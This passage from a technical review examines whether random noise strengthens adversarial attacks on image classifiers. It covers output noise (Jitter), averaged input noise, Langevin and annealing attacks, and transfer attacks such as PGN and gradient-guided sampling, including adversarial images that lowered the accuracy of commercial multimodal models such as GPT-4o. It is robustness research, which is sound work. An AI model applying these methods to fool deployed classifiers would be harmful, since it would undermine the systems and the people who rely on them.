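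Averaged over the 30 models, Jitter produced 155% more pairs than DLR, 52% more than CW and 36% more than cross-entropy. It also produced 57% more than the distance loss without noise. Adding noise to CW and DLR increased their counts by 49% and 56%. These comparisons are good evidence that noise causes the wider spread of classes. On Ding and colleagues' model, the DLR attack had no success with the car and truck classes, while Jitter reached considerably more classes overall.

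It is harder to show that the wider spread causes the extra successes. A pair counts even if only one image out of 10,000 produces it, and an attack that fools more images tends to produce more pairs anyway. Among the older losses, a wider spread also doesn't always accompany more successes. Jitter's lead over cross-entropy is smaller than its lead over CW, which implies that cross-entropy reached more pairs than CW, yet CW fooled more images on 17 of the 21 CIFAR-10 models.

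Schwinn and colleagues also present loss profiles for Ding and colleagues' model as evidence. They drew a straight line from each original image to the final adversarial one and measured the CW loss along it, computed from probabilities instead of logits. The loss crosses zero where the model's prediction becomes wrong. For images that all 19 models had misclassified under the DLR attack, the average loss crossed zero 42% of the way along the line with DLR and 63% of the way with Jitter. The corresponding figures in the journal version are 48% and 87%.

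The average loss rises from the start of the line with DLR, whereas with Jitter it stays flat near the original image and rises later. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that noise lets the attack find directions that look poor at first but lead to misclassification further on. An attack that always follows the steepest slope would tend to miss these directions.

However, the late crossing has a simpler explanation. After a success, Jitter tries to shrink the change while keeping the picture misclassified. The shrunken change ends just past the boundary, so it crosses late in the line even if it has the same direction as DLR's. Suppose DLR's change is 10 units long and crosses the boundary after 4.8 units, or 48% of the way. Shortening that change to 5.5 units would move the crossing to 87% without any exploration.

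This effect could be large, because Jitter's changes had an average Euclidean length of 0.19 across all 30 models, compared with 0.55 for DLR. If we apply these averages to the journal version's profiles, Jitter crosses the boundary after a length of about 0.17 and DLR after about 0.26. The flat start of Jitter's profile is better evidence that noise also changes the direction, although shortening a change also stretches out its first part. Profiles with the shrinking step switched off would show whether the direction changes too.

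Schwinn and colleagues also tracked the loss while attacking images that all 19 models still classified correctly under the DLR attack. The loss barely changed with DLR but changed considerably with Jitter. This comparison puts DLR at a disadvantage because it uses only images on which DLR failed. We would also expect random steps to make the loss fluctuate, whether or not they help the attack.

### Tests by other researchers

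No one appears to have independently replicated the step-by-step test on Jin and Rinard's model or the comparison on 28 models. The closest to an outside test of the noise is a student coursework paper from the National University of Kyiv-Mohyla Academy. In *Adversarial robustness and attacks in Deep Learning*, Кузьменко (2022) ran the torchattacks version of Jitter on 300 CIFAR-10 images against three defended models. He tried three noise strengths with each of three scaling factors. The table gives the percentage accuracy under attack, averaged over the three models.

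| | Scale 5 | Scale 10 | Scale 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.05 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
| σ = 0.10 | 26.7 | 31.7 | 34.8 |
| σ = 0.15 | 28.0 | 32.9 | 37.0 |

More noise made the attack weaker. With the model and scale held fixed, accuracy rose in 16 of the 18 one-step increases in σ. Raising σ from 0.05 to 0.15 increased accuracy by 2.8 points on average, and raising the scale from 5 to 15 increased it by 8.2. In contrast, Schwinn and colleagues found similar performance across these ranges of noise and scale.

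The loss formula gives a reason to expect Кузьменко's pattern. While the model is confident, a larger σ or a larger scale increases the noise relative to the signal, so the attack wastes more of its early steps. If his runs were short, those steps would matter more than they do in a 100-step run of Auto-PGD. The library's version of Jitter also returns its last picture, even if an earlier one fooled the model.

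But the figures look wrong. Wu and colleagues' model, one of the three defences, kept between 30% and 40% accuracy in his tests. Wu and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 models kept 56% and 60% against Schwinn and colleagues' strongest attack. The standard error for 300 images is about three points, so chance can't explain the difference. Even a simple one-step attack left only 48.67% in his tests, which suggests an error in the set-up. He may have used a different model, since Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model kept 29.45% in Schwinn and colleagues' tests.

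Кузьменко also never set σ to zero, so even without these problems his tests could not show whether a little noise is better than none. At most, they suggest that the best settings for one version of Jitter may not suit another.

Other papers use Jitter without measuring the effect of its noise. Schotthöfer and colleagues, for example, ran five steps of Jitter at a single noise strength to compare compressed networks with uncompressed ones.

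Li and colleagues used Jitter on detectors that judge whether a picture is of a familiar kind, such as the classes in CIFAR-10, or an unfamiliar one. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar pictures and measured how often it accepted unfamiliar ones. Ten steps of Jitter raised this error rate less than ten steps of PGD did on all 12 detectors without adversarial training. For one of them, it was 60.59% under Jitter and 70.87% under PGD.

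That isn't evidence against output noise as a way to cause misclassification, because these detectors rely on more than the predicted class. An attack that shrinks its changes to the input once the class is wrong may not change the input enough to confuse them. Li and colleagues also didn't run Jitter without noise, so the noise may have helped, hurt or had no effect.

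## What does noise added to the input or to each step do?

Adding noise to the pixels might correct for a network whose gradients are misleading, because it changes where the attack measures them. Output noise can't, because it changes only how the attack weighs the classes against one another. With input noise, the attack measures the gradient at slightly altered copies of the picture and then discards the copies. Step noise randomly changes the picture itself, and the attack continues from the changed picture.

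### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

A gradient measured at one noisy copy is generally no more reliable than one measured at the picture itself. The benefit comes from averaging over N copies:

g(x) = (1/N) Σ_i ∇L(x + ξ_i)

Each ξ_i is an independent draw of noise, with one random number per pixel. As N grows, the average approaches

E[∇L(x + ξ)] = ∇E[L(x + ξ)]

The two sides are equal because averaging and taking the gradient can be done in either order. The right-hand side is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which gives each picture the average loss of the pictures around it. Unlike output noise, averaged input noise changes the surface the attack climbs and can remove small maxima.

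Averaging over uniform noise between −8/255 and 8/255 smooths the jagged one-pixel loss from earlier, x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The noise range covers almost exactly ten ripples, which cancel, so the slope of the smoothed loss stays within 2% of 1 everywhere. Some of the ripple remains when the average uses finitely many noisy copies of the input.

| Copies averaged | Chance that the average slope points the wrong way |
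|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 50 | 16% |
| 200 | 2% |
| 500 | 0.08% |

Averaging can also help on a flat stretch. Suppose the loss is zero up to x = 0.02 and rises with a slope of 1 after that. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so PGD never moves. With noise uniform between −0.03 and 0.03, a sixth of the copies land on the slope on average, so the smoothed gradient is 1/6 and points toward higher loss. The chance that every copy misses the slope is 16% with ten copies and 1% with 25. If the noise were always smaller than 0.02, no copy would reach the slope.

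This second example is less encouraging for real images. In a picture with 3,072 pixel values, independent noise mostly cancels out, so it moves the picture in any given direction only about 1% as far as the attack can within the same budget. Suppose the loss starts to rise only after the attack has moved every pixel by 0.02 in the right direction. For noise of up to 0.03 per pixel to move the picture that far, it would have to be 64 standard deviations from its mean. Averaging over noise can therefore smooth out small ripples in the loss without helping the attack cross a wide plateau.

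### One noisy gradient per step

Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues, who later developed Jitter, also tested this kind of averaging in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They trace the idea to Burke, Lewis and Overton, who sampled gradients around a point to optimise jagged functions. Wu and colleagues had also averaged over noisy copies of the input to help attacks carry over to other models.

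When Schwinn and colleagues replaced PGD's gradient with the average over N noisy copies on MNIST, the success rate rose with N and levelled off at around 500. At that setting, a run of 100 steps takes 50,000 gradients. Their method, Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradient Descent or DSNGD, avoids this cost by computing one noisy gradient per step and reusing the old ones:

x̂_t = x_t + ξ_t

g_t = Σ_{i≤t} w_i ∇L(x̂_i)

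x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(g_t) )

The attack clips x̂_t to keep its pixels between 0 and 1. It stores each gradient it computes, so a step takes about as long as a step of PGD.

The weights w_i are larger for gradients from points near the current picture. If no pixel of x̂_i differs from the current picture by more than the noise size σ, its gradient has a weight of 1. Otherwise the weight is exp(−10 × distance), where the distance is the largest difference in any pixel. Schwinn and colleagues introduced the weights because attacks that used a plain average were weak.

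The weights matter more when the budget ε is larger. On MNIST, with an ε of 0.3, a distance of 0.6 cuts a gradient's weight to 0.25%. On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8/255, the distance can't exceed about 0.094 if the noise stays within ε, so even the most distant gradient keeps 39% of its weight, and the method is fairly close to a plain average over the whole run.

The attack also learns σ separately for each picture. It starts with σ = ε and updates it by

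σ_{t+1} = σ_t − ∂L(x̂_t)/∂σ

The minus sign means that σ shrinks if wider noise would raise the loss and grows if wider noise would lower it. For small uniform noise, the average loss is roughly L(x) + σ²C/6, where C is the sum of the loss's second derivatives over all pixels. C is negative near a peak, so the noise tends to widen there, where an attack needs to escape, and tends to shrink where the loss curves upward.

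On a CIFAR-10 model with a smooth loss surface, σ shrank to zero. Schwinn and colleagues say this happened because the sampled gradients all pointed the same way, so noise added no information. That can't be the whole reason, because on a perfectly linear surface the updates to σ would average to zero and σ would wander. A slight upward curve, which cross-entropy has even for a linear model, would explain the shrinking.

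### How much DSNGD gained

Schwinn and colleagues tested each gradient attack on 1,000 images, allowed it 2,000 gradient computations per image, and tried several ways of dividing those computations between steps and restarts. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, for five of the nine defences they tested. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and the hidden-space defence constrains the network's internal features.

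| Model | PGD | PGD with momentum | DSNGD | DSNGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against PGD | 92.4 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against PGD | 48.4 | 49.6 | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 59.3 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against a single-step attack | 43.4 | 44.0 | 37.0 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, hidden-space defence | 27.1 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

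On the two ordinary robust CIFAR-10 models, DSNGD lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 1.3 points. On average, it matched PGD's success rate in 74% of PGD's running time. Adding output-diversified starts to plain PGD lowered accuracy on the same models by similar amounts, 1.2 and 1.8 points. Using both methods brought TRADES down to 56.3%, a drop almost as large as the two separate drops combined, so the methods seem to find different images.

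The 6.4-point gain on models trained against a single-step attack is an average over five networks, and one network seems to account for about two thirds of it. DSNGD's success rate on that network was 21.4 points higher than PGD's. The network's loss was almost flat at the original picture and spiky farther from it. On the smooth network where σ shrank to zero, the difference was 0.2 points.

The most dramatic result is on Mustafa and colleagues' hidden-space defence, but noise wasn't necessary for it. A boundary-based attack that uses no such noise also reduced the accuracy to 0.0%. The defended model has very large logits, and Auto-PGD with the CW loss reduced its accuracy to 0.10%. Changing the loss therefore exposes nearly all of the weakness that DSNGD exposed, without noise or stored gradients.

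### Is it the noise or the stored gradients?

Unlike PGD, DSNGD measures gradients at noisy points and averages over past gradients. Schwinn and colleagues don't report a run with σ fixed at zero, which would have separated the effects of these two changes.

PGD with Nesterov momentum is a partial substitute for a test without noise, because it also adds up past gradients but without random noise. It beat plain PGD on only three of the nine defences, and did 5.3 points worse on the hidden-space defence. Reusing past gradients in this form is not enough to beat plain PGD consistently, which is some evidence that the noise helps.

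But momentum and DSNGD use past gradients differently. Momentum reduces the weight of older gradients by a fixed factor at each step, regardless of how far away they were computed. In Lin and colleagues' original version, it also scales every gradient to the same length before adding it, whereas DSNGD adds gradients at their original sizes.

On a model with very large logits, this difference could determine whether the attack succeeds. Suppose that, for some pixel, rounding has left nine gradients with a slope of −10⁻¹², which has the wrong sign, while one gradient from a less saturated picture has the correct slope of 0.01. The plain sum is positive, so the attack moves the pixel the right way. If the gradients are scaled to equal lengths before they are summed, the nine wrong ones can outweigh the right one. If the momentum runs used this scaling, stored gradients alone might explain DSNGD's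 success on the hidden-space defence.

Other tests confirm that the stored gradients matter. When Schwinn and colleagues limited how many past gradients the attack could use on MNIST, its success rate fell. They also found that a longer history made consecutive update directions more alike, which they took as a sign that the attack was estimating the right direction more accurately. The similarity is weak evidence of accuracy, because two consecutive averages share almost all their terms. Even if every gradient were pure noise, the average of the first 100 and the average of the first 101 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.995.

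The full-averaging test on MNIST shows that smoothing can strengthen PGD, but averaging requires many more gradient computations. DSNGD keeps some of that benefit with the same number of gradient computations as PGD, but how much of its gain comes from noise is unknown.

### Step noise and temperature

The standard way to add noise to the step itself comes from physics. The Langevin update is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + η∇L(x_t) + √(2ηT) · n_t )

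where η is the step size, n_t is a new list of standard normal random numbers, one per pixel, and T is the temperature. At T = 0 this is ordinary gradient ascent. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the chance of finding the attack near a picture x becomes proportional to exp(L(x)/T), wherever it started.

The two-pixel cat shows what temperature does. PGD gets stuck at the dog corner, where the loss is 0.701, although the frog corner has a higher loss, 0.877, and fools the model. On the easiest route between them, the loss falls to 0.569. The table gives the long-run chance of being near the frog corner and near that low point, each relative to the chance of being near the dog corner.

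| Temperature | Frog corner | Low point between the corners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45 million | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.88 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the attack would eventually spend nearly all its time at the frog corner, but to get there it would have to cross a region it almost never enters, so a run of realistic length would stay at the dog corner. At a temperature of 1, it crosses easily but spends almost as much time at one corner as at the other. At a temperature of 0.1, it can still cross, and it spends more time at the frog corner, which is higher.

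Simulated annealing starts at a high temperature T and lowers it gradually, which avoids having to choose a single temperature. It usually needs no gradient. At each step it proposes a random change, accepts it if the result is better, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−d/T), where d is how much worse the result is. It therefore explores early on, when it accepts most changes, and accepts almost only improvements once T is small.

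### Why random directions explore so little in a large picture

Random steps look more useful with two pixels than they are in larger images. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the cosine's average absolute value is about 0.014. Where the loss is roughly linear, a random step therefore changes the loss by about 1.4% as much, on average, as a step of the same length along the gradient, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

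Trying many random directions hardly helps, because only about one in 70 million has a cosine above 0.1 with the gradient. Taking many random steps doesn't help much either. In 100 random steps, the picture typically moves only about 0.14 step lengths along any particular useful direction, compared with 100 step lengths if every step followed that direction.

Output noise has an advantage here because it avoids the thousands of directions in which the logits barely change. With ten classes, it searches only the nine dimensions that the Jacobian links to the logits. If those nine directions were at right angles and equally strong, a random direction among them would typically have a cosine of 0.27 with the best one.

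### An annealing attack with surprising results

*SA-FGSM* (Benchaira and Cherif, 2026) reports results that contradict this reasoning. The attack starts from the original picture and runs simulated annealing with normally distributed noise on every pixel, reducing the temperature and the size of the noise as it goes. It then takes one full sign step of length ε from the best picture it found and clips the result to the box. The Swift version proposes 20 random changes, Core 50 and Thorough 81.

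The experiments used two adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. FGSM takes a single sign step from the original picture.

| Network | FGSM | Auto-PGD | Swift | Core | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 30.9 | 35.0 | 85.8 | 84.7 | 83.3 |

A 51-point lead over Auto-PGD by an attack that computes only one gradient is inconsistent with other results on similar models. On typical adversarially trained models, even large sets of attacks lower accuracy by only a point or two more than plain PGD does.

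The size of Core's noise is another reason for doubt. The noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.10, over three times the budget, so the first proposal puts about 75% of pixel values on the edge of the box. From a random corner, the final step leaves a pixel at its limit if it was already on the right side, and otherwise returns it to its original value. Half of the pixels would end up at their original values, which on a linear model would make the attack half as strong as a plain FGSM step.

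Benchaira and Cherif report that their changes have an average Euclidean length of 1.35, against about 1.7 for PGD and FGSM, and conclude that annealing finds a more direct path to misclassification. The clipping explains the shorter length just as well, since the length falls from 1.74 to 1.23 if half of the pixels return to their original values.

More annealing also made the attack weaker. Of these three versions, Swift did best and Thorough worst on both networks, and again on both CIFAR-100 networks. If annealing were finding better regions, a longer search should help. More annealing could have hurt partly because the printed algorithm maximises the negative of the cross-entropy, which favours pictures the model gets right with more confidence. Elsewhere the paper describes minimising the same quantity, so this may be a misprint.

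Random changes this weak would also make the temperature nearly irrelevant. Swift lowers it from 0.5 to 0.06. If a typical change reduces the score by 0.02, the attack accepts it 96% of the time at the start and 72% of the time at the end, so the search stays mostly random.

Benchaira and Cherif didn't test the final step from a random point without annealing, so even if their success rates are right, we can't tell whether annealing caused them. An error in the evaluation seems more likely, and the result needs independent replication before it counts as evidence for annealing.

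### Noise that the attacker can't avoid

More credible evidence comes from classifiers that run on quantum circuits. Their outputs are averages over repeated measurements, called shots, so an attacker who must use the hardware gets only a noisy estimate of the gradient. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *When cheap gradients fail*, treat this measurement noise as Langevin noise. If one shot has variance v, averaging s shots per pixel gives each slope a variance of v/s. A step of size η then has noise of variance η²v/s, which matches the Langevin update at a temperature of

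T = ηv / (2s)

Doubling the number of shots therefore halves the temperature.

They simulated small circuits, for which they could also compute the exact gradient, and attacked four classifiers of downsized MNIST images. They used five steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which balances misclassification against the size of the change to the image. With the best amount of noise, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.3 points more than with the exact gradient for 16-pixel images, 0.9 for 25 pixels and 0.13 for 121. Noise gave no benefit for 64-pixel images.

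Li and colleagues attribute the gains to noise helping the attack escape shallow optima. They averaged results over five draws of the noise, and each gain was more than four standard errors, so lucky draws are unlikely to explain the gains. But they chose the best noise level after trying many, which favours the noisy attack a little. Five steps are also far too few for a Langevin process to settle into its long-run distribution, so the theory is more an analogy here than a prediction. They also didn't compare the noisy attack with an exact one that had restarts.

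The noise the attack can tolerate also falls as pictures get larger. The best setting was about 600 shots per pixel for 25-pixel pictures and 40,000 for 121-pixel pictures, which cuts the noise in each gradient component by a factor of eight. The gradients of these circuits also shrink with size, so part of that cut only keeps the noise in proportion to the gradient. The small gain at 121 pixels gives little reason to expect a large gain at 3,072.

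Noise weakens an attack that takes only one step, because a step in the wrong direction can help only if later steps exploit the new position. On a simulated model with 12 pixels, accuracy after a single-step attack was 46.3% when the gradient was estimated with two shots per pixel, 12.4% with 2,048 shots and 10.0% with the exact gradient.

### When the gradient is tiny almost everywhere

Langevin noise helps an attack cross a dip between two slopes, but it can't supply a direction where there is no slope. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves a version of this limit for training, where the noisy steps change a network's parameters instead of a picture.

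Their networks have to learn a parity function. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the correct output is the product of k of them. A network with one hidden layer of k + 1 units can represent this function exactly. The loss is −1 for a network that does so and 0 for one that has learned nothing.

Training starts from random parameters θ and repeats the update

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇F(θ_t) − ξ_t

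where F is the loss and ξ_t is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Shoshani and Shamir show that after any number of steps that is not exponentially large in k, the loss is almost certainly still within exp(−k/18) of zero. For example, let k be 2,000, with 2,000 inputs, 2,001 hidden units and σ = 1. After 10,000 steps with an ordinary step size, the loss is within 10⁻⁴⁸ of where a useless network would be.

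The proof first shows that the gradient is shorter than exp(−k/18) for nearly all parameters. It then compares the real process with an imaginary one that treats every gradient below that length as zero. The noise is so much larger than these gradients that the two processes have almost the same distribution. The imaginary process is a pure random walk until it reaches a place with a large gradient, which is very unlikely because such places are so rare. Noisy descent therefore behaves almost like a random walk and doesn't find the solution.

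The theorem does not apply directly to attacks. An attack starts from a real picture, not from random parameters, and a trained classifier is very different from a parity function. PGD also uses only the sign of each slope, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one if the signs are right. But the argument does suggest that when a model's gradients have rounded to zero across most of the box, an attack with step noise would be sampling pictures nearly at random. It would then be very unlikely to succeed if misclassified pictures are rare.

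### Random first steps

Random steps are good at moving an attack away from the original picture, even in high dimensions. A single-step attack measures the gradient only at that picture, where it can be misleading. A network trained against single-step attacks can lower its training loss by becoming robust, but it can also do so by bending the loss surface close to each training picture so that the gradient points the wrong way.

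Tramèr and colleagues proposed a single-step attack that begins with a random step of size a, smaller than ε:

x′ = x + a · r

x_adv = x′ + (ε − a) · sign(∇L(x′))

Here r is a list of random signs. Suppose the loss in one pixel has a slope of 1, except within 0.005 of the original value, where the slope is −1. With a budget of 0.03, the plain step moves the wrong way and lowers the loss by 0.02. If the attack first moves 0.015 in either direction, it measures the slope of 1 and ends with the loss either 0.02 higher or unchanged.

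Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 4/255 with random signs moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 0.87 from the original, but typically only about 0.013 along any given direction. The step therefore moves it out of a small distorted region around the original but makes almost no progress toward a misclassified picture.

A random first step doesn't overcome every kind of masking. Schwinn and colleagues' spiky CIFAR-10 network came from single-step training that follows a recipe by Wong and colleagues, which already includes a random first step. The random step also uses up part of the budget, and on a linear model, using half of the budget for random signs halves the attack's average effect. A random start barely weakens PGD, because later steps can move each pixel back to the side where it raises the loss.

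## Does noise help against a model the attacker cannot inspect?

Noise helps much more in transfer attacks than in the attacks described so far. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial picture on a surrogate model and then tries it on a target whose gradients they can't compute. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, the surrogate was ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. A ten-step attack fooled it on 99.8% of pictures but fooled eight other models on only 28.6% on average. Averaging the attack's gradients over noisy copies of the picture raised the success rate on the other models to 63.7%.

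In a transfer attack, exploitation means reaching a high loss on the surrogate, and exploration means finding input changes that also work on other models. White-box attacks explore to escape flat regions of the loss, whereas transfer attacks look for flat regions where the loss is high and try to stay there.

### Why a flat region might help

Suppose that, along one direction, a ten-class surrogate's loss has a peak of height 4 and width 0.004 and a plateau of height 2.6 and width 0.04, and is low everywhere else. The target's loss has the same shape but is shifted by 0.01 along that direction. An attack that only maximises the surrogate's loss would end at the centre of the peak, where the target's loss is low and the target probably classifies the picture correctly. A picture at the centre of the surrogate's plateau is also on the target's plateau, where a loss of 2.6 guarantees a misclassification.

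The flat regions where attacks stall have a low loss, and the model still classifies images there correctly. An image that saturates the softmax can lie in a flat region and fool no model. An attack that sought only small gradients could end up in such a region, so transfer methods that seek flatness also reward a high loss.

### Averaging over noisy copies

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) proposed the variance-reduced attack, which replaces each gradient with an average of nearby gradients. They reasoned that the loss surfaces of two accurate models are similar on a large scale but differ in their small ripples. Averaging removes the surrogate's ripples and keeps more of what the models share.

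Two measurements support this. Across 5,000 images, the surrogate's averaged gradient became more similar to the target's gradient as more copies were averaged. Wu and colleagues also split one image's gradient on a ResNet-34 surrogate into the averaged gradient and the remainder. A small move along either part fooled the surrogate, but only a move along the averaged part easily fooled the target, a DenseNet-121.

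They then compared attacks that each used 100 gradients per image, with a budget of 15/255. The plain attack took 100 short steps, and the variance-reduced attack took five longer steps with 20 noisy copies at each. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled the target. Its five-gradient column comes from a separate experiment by the same team on a different random sample of images.

| Surrogate and target | 5 plain steps | 100 plain steps | 5 averaged steps |
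|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 58.7 | 62.2 | 82.2 |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 15.9 | 24.1 | 49.2 |

In the 100-gradient comparison, averaging beat the plain attack on all 20 pairs of models. It raised the success rate by 19 to 33 points on every pair except two, where the plain attack already succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is strong evidence for noise, because using the same computation for more plain steps recovered only a small part of the gain.

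For averaging to help, the surrogate must still have learned something that the target shares. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised the success rate from a ResNet-20 surrogate to a DenseNet target from 85.9% to 97.6%, though the averaged attack used 20 times as many gradients. When the surrogate was LeNet, a small network with 76.9% accuracy on ordinary images, the rate rose only from 30.6% to 31.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet's decision boundaries differ too much from those of more accurate models.

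The noise works best at a standard deviation of about 15/255 for one surrogate and 20/255 for another. Less noise smooths the gradient too little, and more noise averages it over images too unlike the original. Other random changes to the image can have a similar effect. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) reports that its combinations of image alterations made gradients smoother and improved transfer.

### Penalising steep surroundings

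Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, look for flat regions explicitly. Their attack, Penalizing Gradient Norm or PGN, draws a noisy copy x′ of the current picture and tries to increase

L(x′) − λ‖∇L(x′)‖

The first term rewards a high loss, and the second penalises a steep slope, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The exact gradient of the penalty requires second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. PGN estimates them by comparing the gradient at x′ with the gradient a short distance α downhill. If v is the downhill direction, the combined gradient is approximately

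(1 − δ) ∇L(x′) + δ ∇L(x′ + αv), where δ = λ/α

Ge and colleagues set δ to 0.5, so the attack averages the two gradients. It repeats this for 20 copies at each of ten steps, which takes 400 gradients per image. The noise changes each pixel by up to three times the budget. The copies can lie outside the box because the attack discards them after computing their gradients.

The noise contributes far more than the penalty. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, PGD with momentum fooled six other models 33.9% of the time on average. Adding the penalty without random copies raised this to 37.7%, and the full attack, which includes the random copies, reached 72.8%.

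Ge and colleagues also ran a test that nearly removes the penalty but keeps the noise. As α shrinks, the two gradients become almost identical, leaving an ordinary average over noisy copies. When they made α about 600 times smaller, success on Inception-v4 fell from 91.6% to 85.3%, still far above the momentum attack's 51.0%. On two other targets, success fell by 5.6 and 6.7 points. Both versions compute the same number of gradients, so these drops are a fair estimate of the penalty's contribution. The gain over the momentum attack is much larger, but that attack used only ten gradients, so the two attacks weren't compared at equal computation.

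### A maximin search for flatness

Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, define a good region as one where the expected loss is high and the loss varies little. Their attack solves a maximin problem:

max over x of min over x′_i of [ E(L) − λσ(L) ]

Here E(L) and σ(L) are the mean and standard deviation of the loss over 20 copies x′_i. The attack draws each copy at random, changing pixels by up to twice the budget, then moves it slightly to lower the score in brackets. Raising the score at these points should raise it throughout the neighbourhood. To save computation, the attack uses gradients stored at the previous two steps to estimate which direction lowers the score. It therefore needs 200 gradients per image, half as many as PGN.

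With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack fooled ResNet-101 on 86.2% of images, compared with 81.2% for PGN. On a network trained to resist transferred examples, it succeeded on 51.9% of images, compared with 45.3% for PGN.

The penalty on variation probably did not produce these gains. Differentiating the score gives each copy's gradient a weight proportional to 1 − λ(L_i − E)/σ, where L_i is that copy's loss. The paper sets λ to the step size divided by the number of steps, or about 0.0006. With 20 copies, the penalty changes each copy's weight by at most 0.3%. If the printed setting is correct, any gain over plain noise must come almost entirely from moving the copies.

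### Guiding each sample with the previous gradient

Gradient-guided sampling moves its copies uphill. Plain random sampling measures gradients at x + n_i, where n_i is a list of random numbers, one per pixel. Gradient-guided sampling measures them at

x̂_i = x + |n_i| · sign(g_{i−1})

where g_{i−1} is the gradient at the previous copy. The size of each pixel's change is random, but its direction follows that gradient. The attack averages the gradients from all the copies, adds momentum and takes a sign step.

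This greatly changes where the copies lie. The test images have 268,203 pixel values, so the cosine between a plain random change and any chosen direction is typically about 0.002. A guided change has a cosine of about 0.87 with the sign of the previous gradient, so it is closer to a long look-ahead step than to ordinary noise.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and nine models: four convolutional networks, two vision transformers and three networks trained on adversarial examples. The attack had a budget of 16/255 and ran for ten steps, with 20 copies per step. Noise changed each pixel by up to 32/255. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent for adversarial images built on ResNet-50.

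| Sampling method | Gradients per image | ResNet-50 | Average of eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 10 | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| Plain noise | 200 | 97.3 | 63.7 |
| Guided by the sum of earlier gradients | 200 | 97.5 | 58.8 |
| Guided by the previous gradient | 200 | 99.3 | 79.9 |

Plain noise accounts for 35 points of the total gain on the targets, and guidance adds 16. Comparing the two is fair because both use 200 gradients. The attack without copies used only a twentieth of that computation, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that giving it more steps would not have closed most of the gap.

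Guiding the copies by the sum of earlier gradients did worse than plain noise, probably because the first few gradients kept influencing every later copy. The ablation doesn't include guided copies with a fixed step size, so it can't show whether the remaining randomness matters.

The next table compares average success on the eight targets for three surrogates, excluding each surrogate's score against itself. Variance tuning, from *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021), uses the gradients at noisy neighbours to correct the original gradient rather than replacing it with their average. ViT-B is a vision transformer.

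| Attack | Gradients per image | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| Variance tuning | 200 | 48.1 | 46.1 | 53.9 |
| PGN | 400 | 73.8 | 58.6 | 72.3 |
| Gradient-guided sampling | 200 | 79.9 | 65.4 | 81.3 |

Gradient-guided sampling beat PGN on all three surrogates with half as many gradients. It did not consistently beat Qiu and colleagues' method, which uses the same number of gradients. On five shared targets, its average success rate was 82.3% compared with 72.4% when ResNet-50 was the surrogate, but 63.5% compared with 64.5% when Inception-v3 was.

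The ranking of the best methods also varies between papers. For attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, Qiu and colleagues report 90.2% for their method and 86.8% for PGN. The gradient-guided sampling experiments reversed the order, with 80.2% for Qiu's method and 85.0% for PGN. Differences of a few points between these methods may therefore depend on the implementation.

Targeted attacks rarely transfer, even with gradient guidance. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the momentum attack reached its chosen class on 98.1% of images there but almost never on the target models. PGN raised success on the target models to only 1.5% and lowered it on the surrogate to 49.5%. Gradient-guided sampling reached 8.5% on the target models and still succeeded on 90.7% of images on the surrogate.

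The same study tested five commercial multimodal models from 2024, including GPT-4o, with untargeted adversarial images built using three surrogates together. Each model had to decide whether a picture matched its correct label. Average accuracy was 79.2% on clean pictures, 74.7% under the momentum attack, 56.8% under PGN and 47.5% under gradient-guided sampling. The reported results don't include plain noise averaging, so we can't tell how much the guidance contributed.

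### Does flatness cause transfer?

Qiu and colleagues compared flatness with transfer for nine attacks, using two measures of flatness. The first was the loss slope, the average change in the surrogate's loss per unit of distance to random nearby points. Its rank correlation with success on the targets was −0.90 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and −0.87 with Inception-v3, so flatter examples tended to transfer better. The second, which they consider the better indicator, was the standard deviation of the loss over nearby points. They report correlations of −0.92 and −1 for it, although the values they print give −0.88 and −0.95.

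Differences in computation could explain part of this pattern. The three attacks that transferred worst used ten gradients per image, while the other six used at least 200. Among those six, the correlations with slope are still −0.83 and −0.77, but six attacks are too few to settle the question.

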